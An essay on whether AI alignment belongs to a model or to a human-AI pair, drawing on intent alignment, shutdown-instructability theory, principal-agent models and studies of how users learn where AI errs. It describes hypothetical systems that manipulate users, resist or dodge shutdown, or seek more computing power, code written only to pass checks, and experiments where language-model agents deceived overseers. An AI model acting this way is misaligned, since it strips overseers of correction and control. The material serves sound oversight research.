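# Is AI Alignment a Property of a Model or of a Human-AI Pair?

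## What does it mean to say that an AI system is aligned, and with whom?

AI alignment is the field of research concerned with getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Researchers, companies and journalists usually describe a system as aligned or misaligned in itself. This model-level account treats alignment as a fact about the system, whoever uses or oversees it. Relational accounts hold that a system is aligned only relative to an overseer with certain abilities or knowledge, so the same system could be aligned for an expert and not for a novice. The philosopher Travis LaCroix, among others, treats alignment as relational. The disagreement is partly about AI systems and partly about the word "aligned", and it is hard to make progress on the question about systems while the meaning of the word is unclear.

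Most of these systems run on language models, programs trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Prediction alone does not make a helpful assistant, so developers train the model further. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. RLHF therefore rewards what people approve of when they look at it, which may differ from what they would approve of if they fully understood it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects to the hope that such training could replace oversight, because that hope assumes that users' preferences are a reliable proxy for how well they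 oversee.

The overseer of a system is the person or group who directs it, judges its work and can correct or stop it. A pair is one system together with one overseer or user in a given setting. Someone can hold the position of overseer without doing much overseeing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably for safe and routine commands, but at that rate users may not be reading them closely. To oversee a system properly, a person needs, among other things, a mental model of it, which is an internal picture they use to predict what it will do. Someone who has found a chatbot dependable on spelling but shaky on long sums has a simple mental model of it and knows to check the sums.

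### A definition with two parties

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Many researchers still start from this definition, which is usually called intent alignment. Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what their employer wants.

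Christiano explicitly defines alignment by motives, not by knowledge or ability. Suppose A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. An aligned assistant may also misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not realise that H would mind. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. In deciding whether to ask H about the fruit, A should weigh how much the decision matters to H against how annoying the question would be, and it can misjudge that too. Knowing H better would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned.

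Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. Its motives cannot simply be inferred from the objective its developers trained it on, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximise it. Christiano considers "what H wants" even more problematic, because working out what the phrase means is itself part of the alignment problem.

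Not everyone uses the word this way. In *Position*, a paper on the competing senses of "AI alignment", Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) describe a common usage in which a system is aligned if it reliably does what people want of it, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. They find this usage in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, which counts untruthful or unhelpful answers as a failure of alignment with users. The apples are a case of misalignment by that standard but an honest mistake by Christiano's. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether a given system is aligned may result from people using the word differently.

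### One place or two

Christiano's definition names two parties, however one understands "trying". Jha and colleagues point out that the word "alignment" describes a binary relation, so anyone who uses it should say what is being aligned and to what. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on what happens when the human side has conflicting wants, also treats alignment as a relation and concludes that the nature of H affects what alignment means in practice.

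Logicians distinguish one-place predicates, such as "is made of steel", from two-place predicates, such as "is taller than". *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates how easily people confuse them. Old science-fiction magazine covers often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Fred, the artist, assumes that the monster would find the woman attractive because she has soft skin instead of slimy scales. He mistakenly treats attractiveness as a one-place predicate that applies to the woman, when it is a two-place predicate that relates an admirer to the one admired. Similarly, whether a building stands on the left side of a road depends on the direction of travel.

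A two-place function can, however, yield one-place functions through a technique programmers call currying. The function plus takes two numbers, so plus(2, 3) gives 5. Supplying only the 2 leaves a one-place function that adds 2 to any number. Similarly, supplying only Fred to the attractiveness function leaves Fred's standard, which one could write out in terms of curves, skin and clothing without mentioning Fred. The monster could apply this standard too and would get the same score for the woman as Fred does, though it has no interest in the result.

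The same holds for "aligned with", which we can write as Aligned(A, H). If H is a particular hospital, "aligned with the hospital" becomes a one-place property that each AI system either has or lacks, and outsiders can agree on which systems have it. People who call a model aligned without saying with whom are not necessarily confused. They may have silently fixed H as the developer, a typical user, or humanity at large, and they go wrong only if they forget that they did so.

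Grammar alone therefore doesn't show that the relational accounts are correct. Christiano's definition refers to H only through what H wants. Suppose two operators want exactly the same thing from A, but one understands A well and the other hardly at all. A is intent-aligned with both or with neither, because it either is or is not trying to do that thing. On a relational account, A can be aligned with one and not the other. Both accounts can treat alignment as a relation between an AI and a person, but they disagree about which facts about the person matter.

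Christiano grants in his essay that if an assistant is so limited that it cannot recognise or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. A defender of a relational account could fairly ask why a similar limitation in H, such as being unable to make sense of the assistant, should not matter too.

### Values, circumstances and understanding

Alignment might depend on people in at least three ways, which are often conflated in arguments about it. The most familiar concerns whose values count. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, where its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out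 of the data because he wants no racial bias. The program picks up correlates of race, such as names and addresses, and its decisions are still biased, so the system does not meet its own operator's goals. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. His system does what he wants but is socially misaligned. Whether it is "aligned" depends on whose goals set the standard, but this does not support the relational accounts defined above, because neither of Korinek and Balwit's definitions refers to how well anybody understands the system.

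The same output can be harmless to one person and harmful to another. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used two sets of instructions for a model that was to supply examples of good behaviour. For adult users, the instructions told the model to give general guidance on topics like health and finance, and to avoid refusing requests that were benign or only slightly edgy. For children, they told it to keep its answers strictly age-appropriate, refuse gently, and suggest talking to a trusted adult. For similar reasons, people dispute whether safety is a property of models at all. But a child's vulnerability to an answer is a fact about the child's situation, and would remain even if the child could predict the model's answers perfectly.

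The model-level and relational accounts disagree about the role of understanding, meaning who can model the system well enough to direct, check and correct it. In real cases, the three kinds of dependence, on values, circumstances and understanding, tend to occur together. A child has different interests from an adult, is more easily harmed, and is probably a worse judge of the system. Isolating the effect of understanding requires a case in which values and circumstances stay the same.

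### Three theses and a coding assistant

Suppose a senior engineer and a beginner use the same coding assistant. The details come from a task in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people oversee coding agents. Each user asks for a program that keeps a running total of a member's charges and distinguishes approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. Both receive the same code, which ignores refunds instead of subtracting them but passes all the checks supplied with the task. The engineer enters a charge and an equal refund, sees that the balance isn't zero, and has the fault fixed. The beginner reruns the supplied example, asks the assistant to review its own work, and submits the program. Suppose also that both wanted correct balances and that a wrong balance would do the same damage in either workplace.

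Someone who thinks that the difference between these two users matters to alignment could mean any of the following:

- Constitutive thesis: being aligned partly consists in the overseer's ability to model the system.
- Evidential thesis: only an overseer with that ability can know that the system is aligned.
- Causal thesis: good outcomes depend on there being such an overseer.

Under Christiano's definition of intent alignment, whether the assistant is aligned depends on why the refunds are missing, not on the engineer's skill. If the assistant was trying to produce correct balances and made a mistake, it is aligned with both users. If it was only trying to write code that would pass the checks, it is aligned with neither.

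If the constitutive thesis is true, the same assistant, with the same aims, may be aligned for the engineer and not for the beginner. Legibility works this way too. A page of Georgian is legible to people who read Georgian, and there is no further question of whether it is legible in itself. The thesis has some odd consequences. The assistant would fail to be aligned for the beginner even when its code was faultless, and it could become aligned for the beginner after a programming course, with no change to the model. A defender can reply that a page becomes legible to a student in the same way and nobody finds that strange. The word "partly" in the thesis also matters, because an engineer who could foresee every detail of an assistant's sabotage would understand it very well but would not have an aligned assistant.

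The evidential thesis is compatible with a purely model-level account. A crack inside a bridge is there whether or not anyone can detect it, and an inspector with the right instruments can find it when a pedestrian can't. Likewise, the assistant is either aligned or not, even though the beginner cannot tell which. But the thesis as stated is probably too strong. The beginner could learn about the assistant from the engineer, as most of us learn about bridges from inspectors, so at most the thesis limits who can know at first hand. The engineer's own knowledge is also more limited than it looks. The refund test exposed a fault in the code but did not show what the assistant was trying to do, since an honest slip and a narrow aim at passing the checks could produce the same line.

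The fact that a beginner cannot tell whether the assistant is aligned does not by itself show that it is not aligned for the beginner. That conclusion requires the further premise that there is no fact about alignment beyond what the overseer could find out, which a defender of the model-level account will reject. The reverse inference also fails. If the constitutive thesis were true, a third person could test the beginner, find no grasp of how the assistant behaves, and so know that this pair falls short, even though the beginner did not know this.

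The causal thesis, by contrast, can be tested by measurement. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, and in two of the six the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the visible checks. Participants who rated themselves beginners fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the beginners' figure amounts to about two tasks out of twelve. Success rates on individual tasks also ranged from 8% to 75%. Still, the trend is what the causal thesis predicts, and differences in the agent's aims cannot explain it because the researchers planted the defects. For the same reason, the result does not support the constitutive thesis. A defender of the model-level account would also expect this pattern from a fallible assistant and users of unequal skill.

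Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether hidden defects remained. Of the 43 unresolved hidden defects with a recorded confidence rating, 34 were in programs that participants had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence that the requirements were met. General wariness of AI may not help much either. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who write software by prompting an AI, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups described the code's quality similarly, including that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems. But non-developers were more likely than the others to report giving up on a fault because they could not understand the code. These are self-reports, and Fawzy and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis that there is a gap between being aware of such problems and acting on them.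 The hypothesis fits the beginner in the example, who may correctly believe that AI code contains hidden errors but not know that this program's error is in the refunds.

How a person works with the assistant also matters. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, code that users left almost entirely to the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. A senior engineer in a hurry could leave the code to the agent in this way. But according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, most such engineers plan the work and supervise the agent closely.

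"Senior engineer" may also be the wrong measure of expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the particular task. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, against 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, the rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else. These figures need some care, because verified success can rest on passing tests or on the user's own confirmation, and the beginner's faulty billing program would have had both. But the paper also describes an accountant who has never used Python, tells the agent exactly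 which rules a reconciliation script must enforce, and catches the case it mishandles at the end of the month. That accountant would very likely have noticed the missing refunds, which a senior engineer who knew nothing about billing might have overlooked.

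## How can the safety of one system depend on who oversees it?

The billing program with the missing refunds does damage only if nobody catches the fault in time. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a mathematical account of cases like this, where the outcome depends on both what a system does and whether a person stops it when they should. Their theory covers only one kind of correction, switching the system off, so they can state exactly what the system and the overseer must each contribute.

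### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The paper's running example is a future chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some of its users would be better off ending the conversation. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or it could ignore the request and open a new chat window. The user is in control only if the chatbot does neither.

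Carey and Everitt model such cases as a shutdown problem with five steps. The system makes a first decision, which may influence the person. The person then asks it to shut down or lets it carry on. The system makes a second decision, which may or may not follow the request. It then either shuts down, along with any other systems it has set to work, or keeps running. Finally, the person ends up better or worse off by an amount U, their utility, where 0 is neutral. A policy specifies what the system does in each situation, and it is beneficial if the expected value of U (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least 0.

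The theory depends on three conditions. In the formulas, H = 0 means the person requests shutdown, S = 0 means the system shuts down, E means expected value, and U_stop is the person's utility if the system stops.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person requests shutdown, the system certainly shuts down. The "do" marks a hypothetical request, so the condition also covers situations in which this person would never ask.
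- Vigilance: if E[U | what the person knows] < E[U_stop | what the person knows], then H = 0. The person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- Caution: E[U_stop] ≥ 0. Stopping the system does no harm on average.

A person can request shutdown more often than necessary and still be vigilant. Someone who knows nothing about the system can be vigilant by always requesting shutdown, and the more they learn about what it will do, the less often they need to ask. Without caution, a system running an electricity network might make itself so hard to do without that switching it off would be a disaster, and then even a vigilant person would leave it on.

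Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. They prove that every such policy is beneficial. The proof divides the situations a person might face by whether stopping or continuing has the higher expected utility, given what the person knows. When stopping is better, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient system complies, so the person gets the value of stopping. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy therefore does at least as well as stopping every time, which has a value of at least 0 because the policy is cautious.

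The proof fails without vigilance, because an obedient system will keep doing harm if nobody tells it to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore describe shutdown instructability as "a joint property of the agent and human", which a system has only with a particular person in a particular interaction. They also define it by behaviour and consequences. Corrigibility, the older and looser idea they are formalising, is partly about intentions, since it forbids a system from trying to deceive its programmers. A system with no interest in what its overseer wants could meet all three of Carey and Everitt's conditions, so shutdown instructability is quite different from Christiano's intent alignment.

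### The same system with an expert and a novice

Suppose a system obeys every request to stop and does nothing to influence its overseer. Each task is harmful with probability 0.3 and otherwise useful. Completing a harmful task is worth −10, completing a useful one is worth +2, and stopping is worth 0. An expert overseer spots 90% of the harmful tasks in time to stop them, and a novice spots 20%. Neither ever mistakes a useful task for a harmful one.

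Useful tasks contribute 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average, whoever oversees the system, but the loss from harmful tasks depends on how many the overseer misses. The expert misses a tenth of them, for an average loss of 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3 and a net value of +1.1. The novice misses four fifths of them, for an average loss of 2.4 and a net value of −1.0, so the same obedient system that benefits the expert harms the novice.

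The novice in this calculation stops the system only when they spot harm, which is not enough to be vigilant. Out of 100 tasks, 94 look fine to the novice, but 24 of those are harmful. Letting one of the 94 run is worth about −1.1 on average, so a vigilant novice would have to stop those too, and so would stop every task. Of the 73 tasks that look fine to the expert, only 3 are harmful, and letting one of the 73 run is worth about +1.5 on average.

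| Overseer | When they stop the system | Expected value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Never | −1.6 |
| Novice | On spotting harm | −1.0 |
| Vigilant novice | Every time | 0 |
| Expert | On spotting harm | +1.1 |

An overseer who spots a fraction d of the harmful tasks, and stops only those, gets 1.4 − 3(1 − d) per task. This equals zero when d is 8/15, or about 53%. Overseers who spot a larger share than that can let a task run if it looks fine, while those who spot a smaller share have to stop every task.

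So the novice can use the system safely only by getting no benefit from it, and only if they know how few harmful tasks they can spot. A novice who wrongly believes they spot 90% of them will behave like the expert and lose 1.0 per task. The programmers who felt sure of code that still contained hidden defects were in roughly this position.

The numbers also depend on the system. If only one task in ten were harmful, the novice would get +1.0, the expert +1.7, and someone who never looked +0.8. Whenever fewer than one task in six is harmful, the system is worth running unattended, though a better overseer still increases the benefit. If the system never did any harm, every user would count as vigilant, even one who never looked, because a vigilant user has to make a request only when continuing would be worse than stopping. A joint property can therefore depend almost entirely on the system.

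Under the definition, the system is also partly responsible for oversight, because its policy has to ensure that the overseer is vigilant. A system that drew attention to its riskiest tasks might raise the novice's rate from 20% to above break-even. Carey and Everitt suggest several such aids, including AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, training a system to spell out the consequences of its proposals, and tools that detect lies from a model's internal workings. An obedient system can also undermine vigilance. In one of their test cases, developers try to make a system indifferent to whether anyone shuts it down. It shuts down whenever asked, but it also manipulates the operator, who then sometimes fails to ask, and the expected utility is −1/4.

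Ensuring vigilance does not rule out every kind of manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might still have no reason to shut it down. The conditions are also hard to apply directly, because vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a developer with a full description of that utility could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. They present the conditions as a target for methods that work without such a description, and expect some existing methods to fall short because the theory requires vigilance with probability 1.

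### Shutting down without being asked

Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define a property that needs no instruction from the human. A policy is shutdown aligned if the system shuts down whenever continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping, given the information available to the person. Almost the same proof shows that a cautious policy with this property is also beneficial. In the example above, a system that recognised every harmful task and stopped by itself would be worth +1.4 per task whether the expert, the novice or nobody oversaw it.

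A shutdown-aligned model may not be safe with every overseer, because its safety can depend on whether it is right about the person. In the chatbot example, one shutdown-aligned policy first manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user requests. It still stops when it should because it has correctly inferred what the user really values. If the user comes to care only about whether the chatbot obeys, the policy's expected utility falls to −1, while shutting down would give 0.

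Another of their test cases has two possible operators who respond differently to manipulation. A system designed to learn and serve its operator's preferences manipulates the operator, then corrects for the distortion it expects in the operator's answers. Its expected utility is above 2/3 if it is right about which operator it has and −2/3 if it is wrong. A system that follows instructions without manipulating the operator gets 2/3 with either one. This second system's safety depends less on who the operator is because it relies on what the operator says rather than on a theory of how the operator thinks.

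Carey and Everitt prove a general version of this advantage. A policy that is obedient and ensures vigilance does at least as well as shutting down, even if the person's values and behaviour change, as long as the change does not make the person less vigilant. Shutdown alignment does not provide this guarantee, which they call non-obstruction. They also consider a cautious system that is uncertain about the person's values and controls its own shutdown. They show that unless this system always shuts down, it can be shutdown aligned only by letting a vigilant person decide and then obeying.

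The theory supports the causal thesis because it derives outcomes partly from what the overseer knows and does. It supports the constitutive thesis only if we call shutdown instructability "alignment", and Carey and Everitt reserve that word for the property that does not require instructions. In their terms, the expert has better control of the system than the novice, but the system need not have different aims when the novice uses it.

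### Shared objectives and unequal information

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the word "alignment" to the relation between a system and the people it serves. LaCroix borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, which studies what can go wrong when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). A homeowner who sells a house through an estate agent is a principal, and so is an employer.

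Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate the framework with a gold mine. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger sum from one third to two thirds. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. If the owner pays a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner also gains from it and so has a reason to work hard, even unobserved. The owner's expected profit then rises to about $1,433.

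Economists call the problem of the miner's unseen effort moral hazard. They use "adverse selection" for cases where the principal cannot assess the agent before hiring, as when only the seller knows a used car's faults, and "non-verifiability" for cases where no third party, such as a court, can check what happened. LaCroix finds a counterpart to each in AI. Developers cannot fully observe how a system learns, users adopt systems whose inner workings nobody can interpret, and people often cannot check whether an output met its objective.

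He concludes that misalignment can arise along three axes:

- Objectives: how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal really wants.
- Information: how far the principal can observe, understand and verify what the system does.
- Principals: which people's interests count, including those who build or use the system and those whom it merely affects.

Predictive policing involves all three. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been more than where crime occurs. It sends more officers to heavily policed areas, they make more arrests there, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. The residents most affected have the least opportunity to inspect or correct the system. LaCroix expects such problems to grow as systems become more general and reach more people. He considers AlphaFold, which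 predicts protein structures, much easier to align because its objective is precise and few people have a direct stake in how it is set.

On this account, alignment is always a matter of degree and relative to some principal. Much of that relativity arises because principals want different things, which a defender of the model-level account can accept. The principal's understanding matters because of the information axis. In a version of the constitutive thesis, LaCroix claims that a system with a perfectly specified objective may still fail to be aligned because nobody can effectively monitor or verify its outputs.

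### Is this misalignment or only an inability to check?

LaCroix presents his claim as an extension of economics, where he says conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. But Laffont, in a draft of a textbook that LaCroix cites, names conflicting objectives and decentralised information as the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. Cases where everyone has the same objective but different information belong to the theory of teams, which studies how colleagues can best coordinate. Rauba and colleagues similarly hold that unequal information alone is not a problem when incentives are fully aligned, because the agent will then report truthfully. LaCroix's earlier paper, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), describes values as misaligned when principal and agent have a conflict of interest, and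 treats unequal information as a contributing factor. LaCroix can adopt a wider definition, but economics gives it little support.

The phrase "even when objectives match" is also ambiguous. LaCroix uses "objective" to mean the objective function, the formal target that developers set for training. Christiano's comparison with evolution shows that a system may end up aiming at something other than what its developers trained it for. LaCroix places this problem on the information axis. But if a system has learned the wrong goal from a perfect objective function, its aims do not match the principal's, and the principal's ignorance only hides the mismatch. If it has learned the right goal and nobody can confirm this, a defender of the model-level account will say that it is aligned but nobody knows it.

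Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on language models pursued goals that nobody had given them and deceived their overseers. LaCroix could answer that artificial agents have no values of their own, only the objectives that people program into them, so there are no hidden aims to be right or wrong about. These experiments make that answer hard to maintain for current systems.

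A better test is a case in which the aims certainly match and unequal information still causes trouble. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, construct one. A human wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant, and both receive exactly the same payoff. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

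| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, and the human follows the same rule as before, the expected payoff rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal way to play. An assistant that wants exactly what the human wants will therefore sometimes act without giving the human a chance to stop it, and so fail Carey and Everitt's test of obedience.

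It would be odd to call this assistant misaligned, since a rational human who understood the game would choose this policy for it. But the human loses some control, and how much depends on what information each side has. The assistant can always wait without any loss if the human has all of its information, and it never needs to wait if it has all of the human's. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits for a human who can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one kind of code without waiting, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

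LaCroix's best reply would start from the payoff that the pair in the original game still loses. If the human could also see the type of code, the assistant could always wait, and the expected payoff would be 2. Because the information is divided, the best they can do is 7/4. They lose a quarter of a point even though the assistant has the right aim and the best available policy, and the human makes no mistake. Rauba and colleagues use the economists' term "agency loss" for the gap between the outcome a principal intends and the outcome they get. Here the loss comes from how knowledge is divided between the two parties, so it belongs to the pair. If people care about alignment because they want the tasks they delegate to turn out as they intended, LaCroix could ask why only losses from bad aims should count as alignment failures.

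The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, gives the reply some support. Kolt (2026) uses it to analyse AI agents, and treats unequal information and discretionary authority as problems alongside loyalty. A perfectly loyal lawyer still serves a client badly if she never tells him what she has agreed to on his behalf. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, also argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. If so, exchanging information is more than a way to check whether objectives match. A hospital's priorities change, and a system that its staff could not talk to would probably stop matching them, however well it matched them at the start.

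The reply gives good reason to pay attention to pairs, but weaker reason to call an unverifiable system misaligned. In the file game, divided information causes a loss because someone has to act without knowing a relevant fact. If a system's aims and outputs are both right but the overseer cannot tell, nothing goes wrong until the overseer acts on that doubt. A novice who stopped a harmless system every time would lose +2 on each useful task. A trusted expert could end that loss by vouching for the system, without changing the system's aims.

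## How do people form expectations about what an AI system will do?

The vigilant novice in the shutdown example had to stop every task because most of the harmful ones looked just like the useful ones. An overseer who knew which kinds of tasks a system fails at could let the rest run. People usually learn this by watching a system succeed and fail a few times and guessing at the pattern. How well they guess depends partly on them and partly on whether the errors form a pattern a person could find.

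### Fewer errors or more predictable ones

Suppose a user has 100 tasks and cannot check the model's answers before relying on them. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to use the model earns 0. An answer is then worth accepting only if its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%.

One model gets 90 of 100 tasks right, and its ten errors are scattered, so no kind of task looks riskier than any other. Accepting every answer earns 90 − 100 = −10. Accepting a random half would still lose 5 on average, so the user does best not to use the model and earn 0. A second model gets 80 right, but its 20 errors all fall in a recognisable group of 25 tasks, such as those involving dates. A user who knows this doesn't use the model for those 25 tasks, which gives up five right answers, and earns 75 from the rest.

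The second model is worth nothing to a user who hasn't noticed its problem with dates. Accepting all of its answers earns 80 − 200 = −120, so that user should decline everything too. A user who is confident that the errors are in a different set of 25 tasks does even worse. If none of those 25 contains an error, the user rejects 25 right answers, accepts all 20 wrong ones, and scores 55 − 200 = −145.

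Whether errors look scattered also depends on the user. Suppose the first model's ten errors all fall within a group of 12 tasks that an expert can recognise but a layperson cannot. The expert declines those 12 and earns 88. The first model is then the better choice for the expert and the second for the layperson, although each model's aims are the same for both users.

### Learning where a system fails

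An AI system's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies how people learn this boundary, using an online game set on an assembly line. Players decide whether objects of different shapes, colours and sizes are defective, and an AI called Marvin recommends an answer. Accepting the recommendation earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. Players can instead press a "compute" button, which always gives the correct answer but earns nothing. Defects follow a randomly generated rule, so players can't use expertise to spot them. Players see the result after every round and can make money only by learning when Marvin errs.

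Bansal and colleagues wrote each error boundary as a logical formula. The formula "small and circle" is a conjunction of two features, and it means that Marvin errs only on small circles. A more complicated boundary joins two conjunctions with "or". For example, a medical system might err on patients who are old and have high blood pressure, or who are young and have low blood pressure. Players earned more when the boundary had one conjunction than when it had two. They generally earned less as the number of visible features increased, since each extra feature adds formulas they might have to consider.

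One player was slow to learn even a simple rule, that Marvin was wrong about small circles. She accepted a bad recommendation on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override those as well, and later slipped up on another small red one. She worked out only after that mistake that the colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. With a second conjunction, she would also have had to work out which rule explained each loss.

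Random errors make learning harder because a single result is no longer enough to show where the AI fails. In some versions of the game, Marvin was right about 15% or 30% of the objects inside the boundary. Players found it harder to learn when to trust Marvin, but the share who made the best choice still rose over time. When Marvin also erred on 15% of the objects outside the boundary, that share barely rose, staying close to 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this, since accepting a recommendation outside the boundary was now worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average instead of 4. Even a player who had found the rule gained little from it.

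These results probably overstate how well people learn. The researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter of players, and the game described every object by a handful of features and reported every mistake immediately. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement gets no list of features and may never find out if the answer was wrong.

### When the system changes

A user's mental model of an AI system can take months to build and become outdated with a single update. Bansal and colleagues' *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly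 patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make wrong decisions about patients she used to get right.

To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for updates:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. Suppose the old system judged 95 of 100 patients correctly, and the new system makes only two errors, both on elderly patients the old system judged correctly. The score is then 93/95, or about 0.98, which looks reassuring even though both errors are in a group the doctor has stopped checking.

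A second definition takes the user into account. An update is locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the person trusts the system. An update that introduces errors on elderly patients could therefore be compatible for a doctor who double-checks the system's output in those cases and incompatible for a colleague who doesn't. Compatibility in this sense is a property of the system and its user together, although it concerns the system's errors and not its aims.

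In a further experiment with Marvin, the researchers raised its accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a game of 150 rounds. For some players the update was compatible. If Marvin had erred on all blue squares, for instance, it might now err only on small ones. These players did better than they would have done without an update. For others, Marvin now erred on objects it used to get right, and these players did worse than those who kept the old Marvin.

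The size of the penalty helps explain this. A player who always knew the boundary would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round with the old Marvin and 3.4 with the new one, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong recommendation costs 16 cents. If the penalty were smaller, or if people had longer to learn the new boundary, they might well earn more with the more accurate system.

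Ordinary training does little to prevent incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000, to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second classifier was always more accurate overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the more accurate predictor of hospital deaths was wrong about 60% of the patients its predecessor had got right. Developers can reduce the problem by adding an extra penalty during training for errors on examples that the old version got right. A moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could require a substantial loss.

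Chatbots now change frequently, and users may get little warning. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a change that happened while researchers were collecting political judgments from the chatbot of the French company Mistral. In September 2026, Mistral moved its users to a new interface, and the main change the researchers could see was a renamed option. But the chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long, its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92. The new judgments were closer to those of other chatbots, so they were not necessarily worse, but they differed from what a regular user would have learned to expect.

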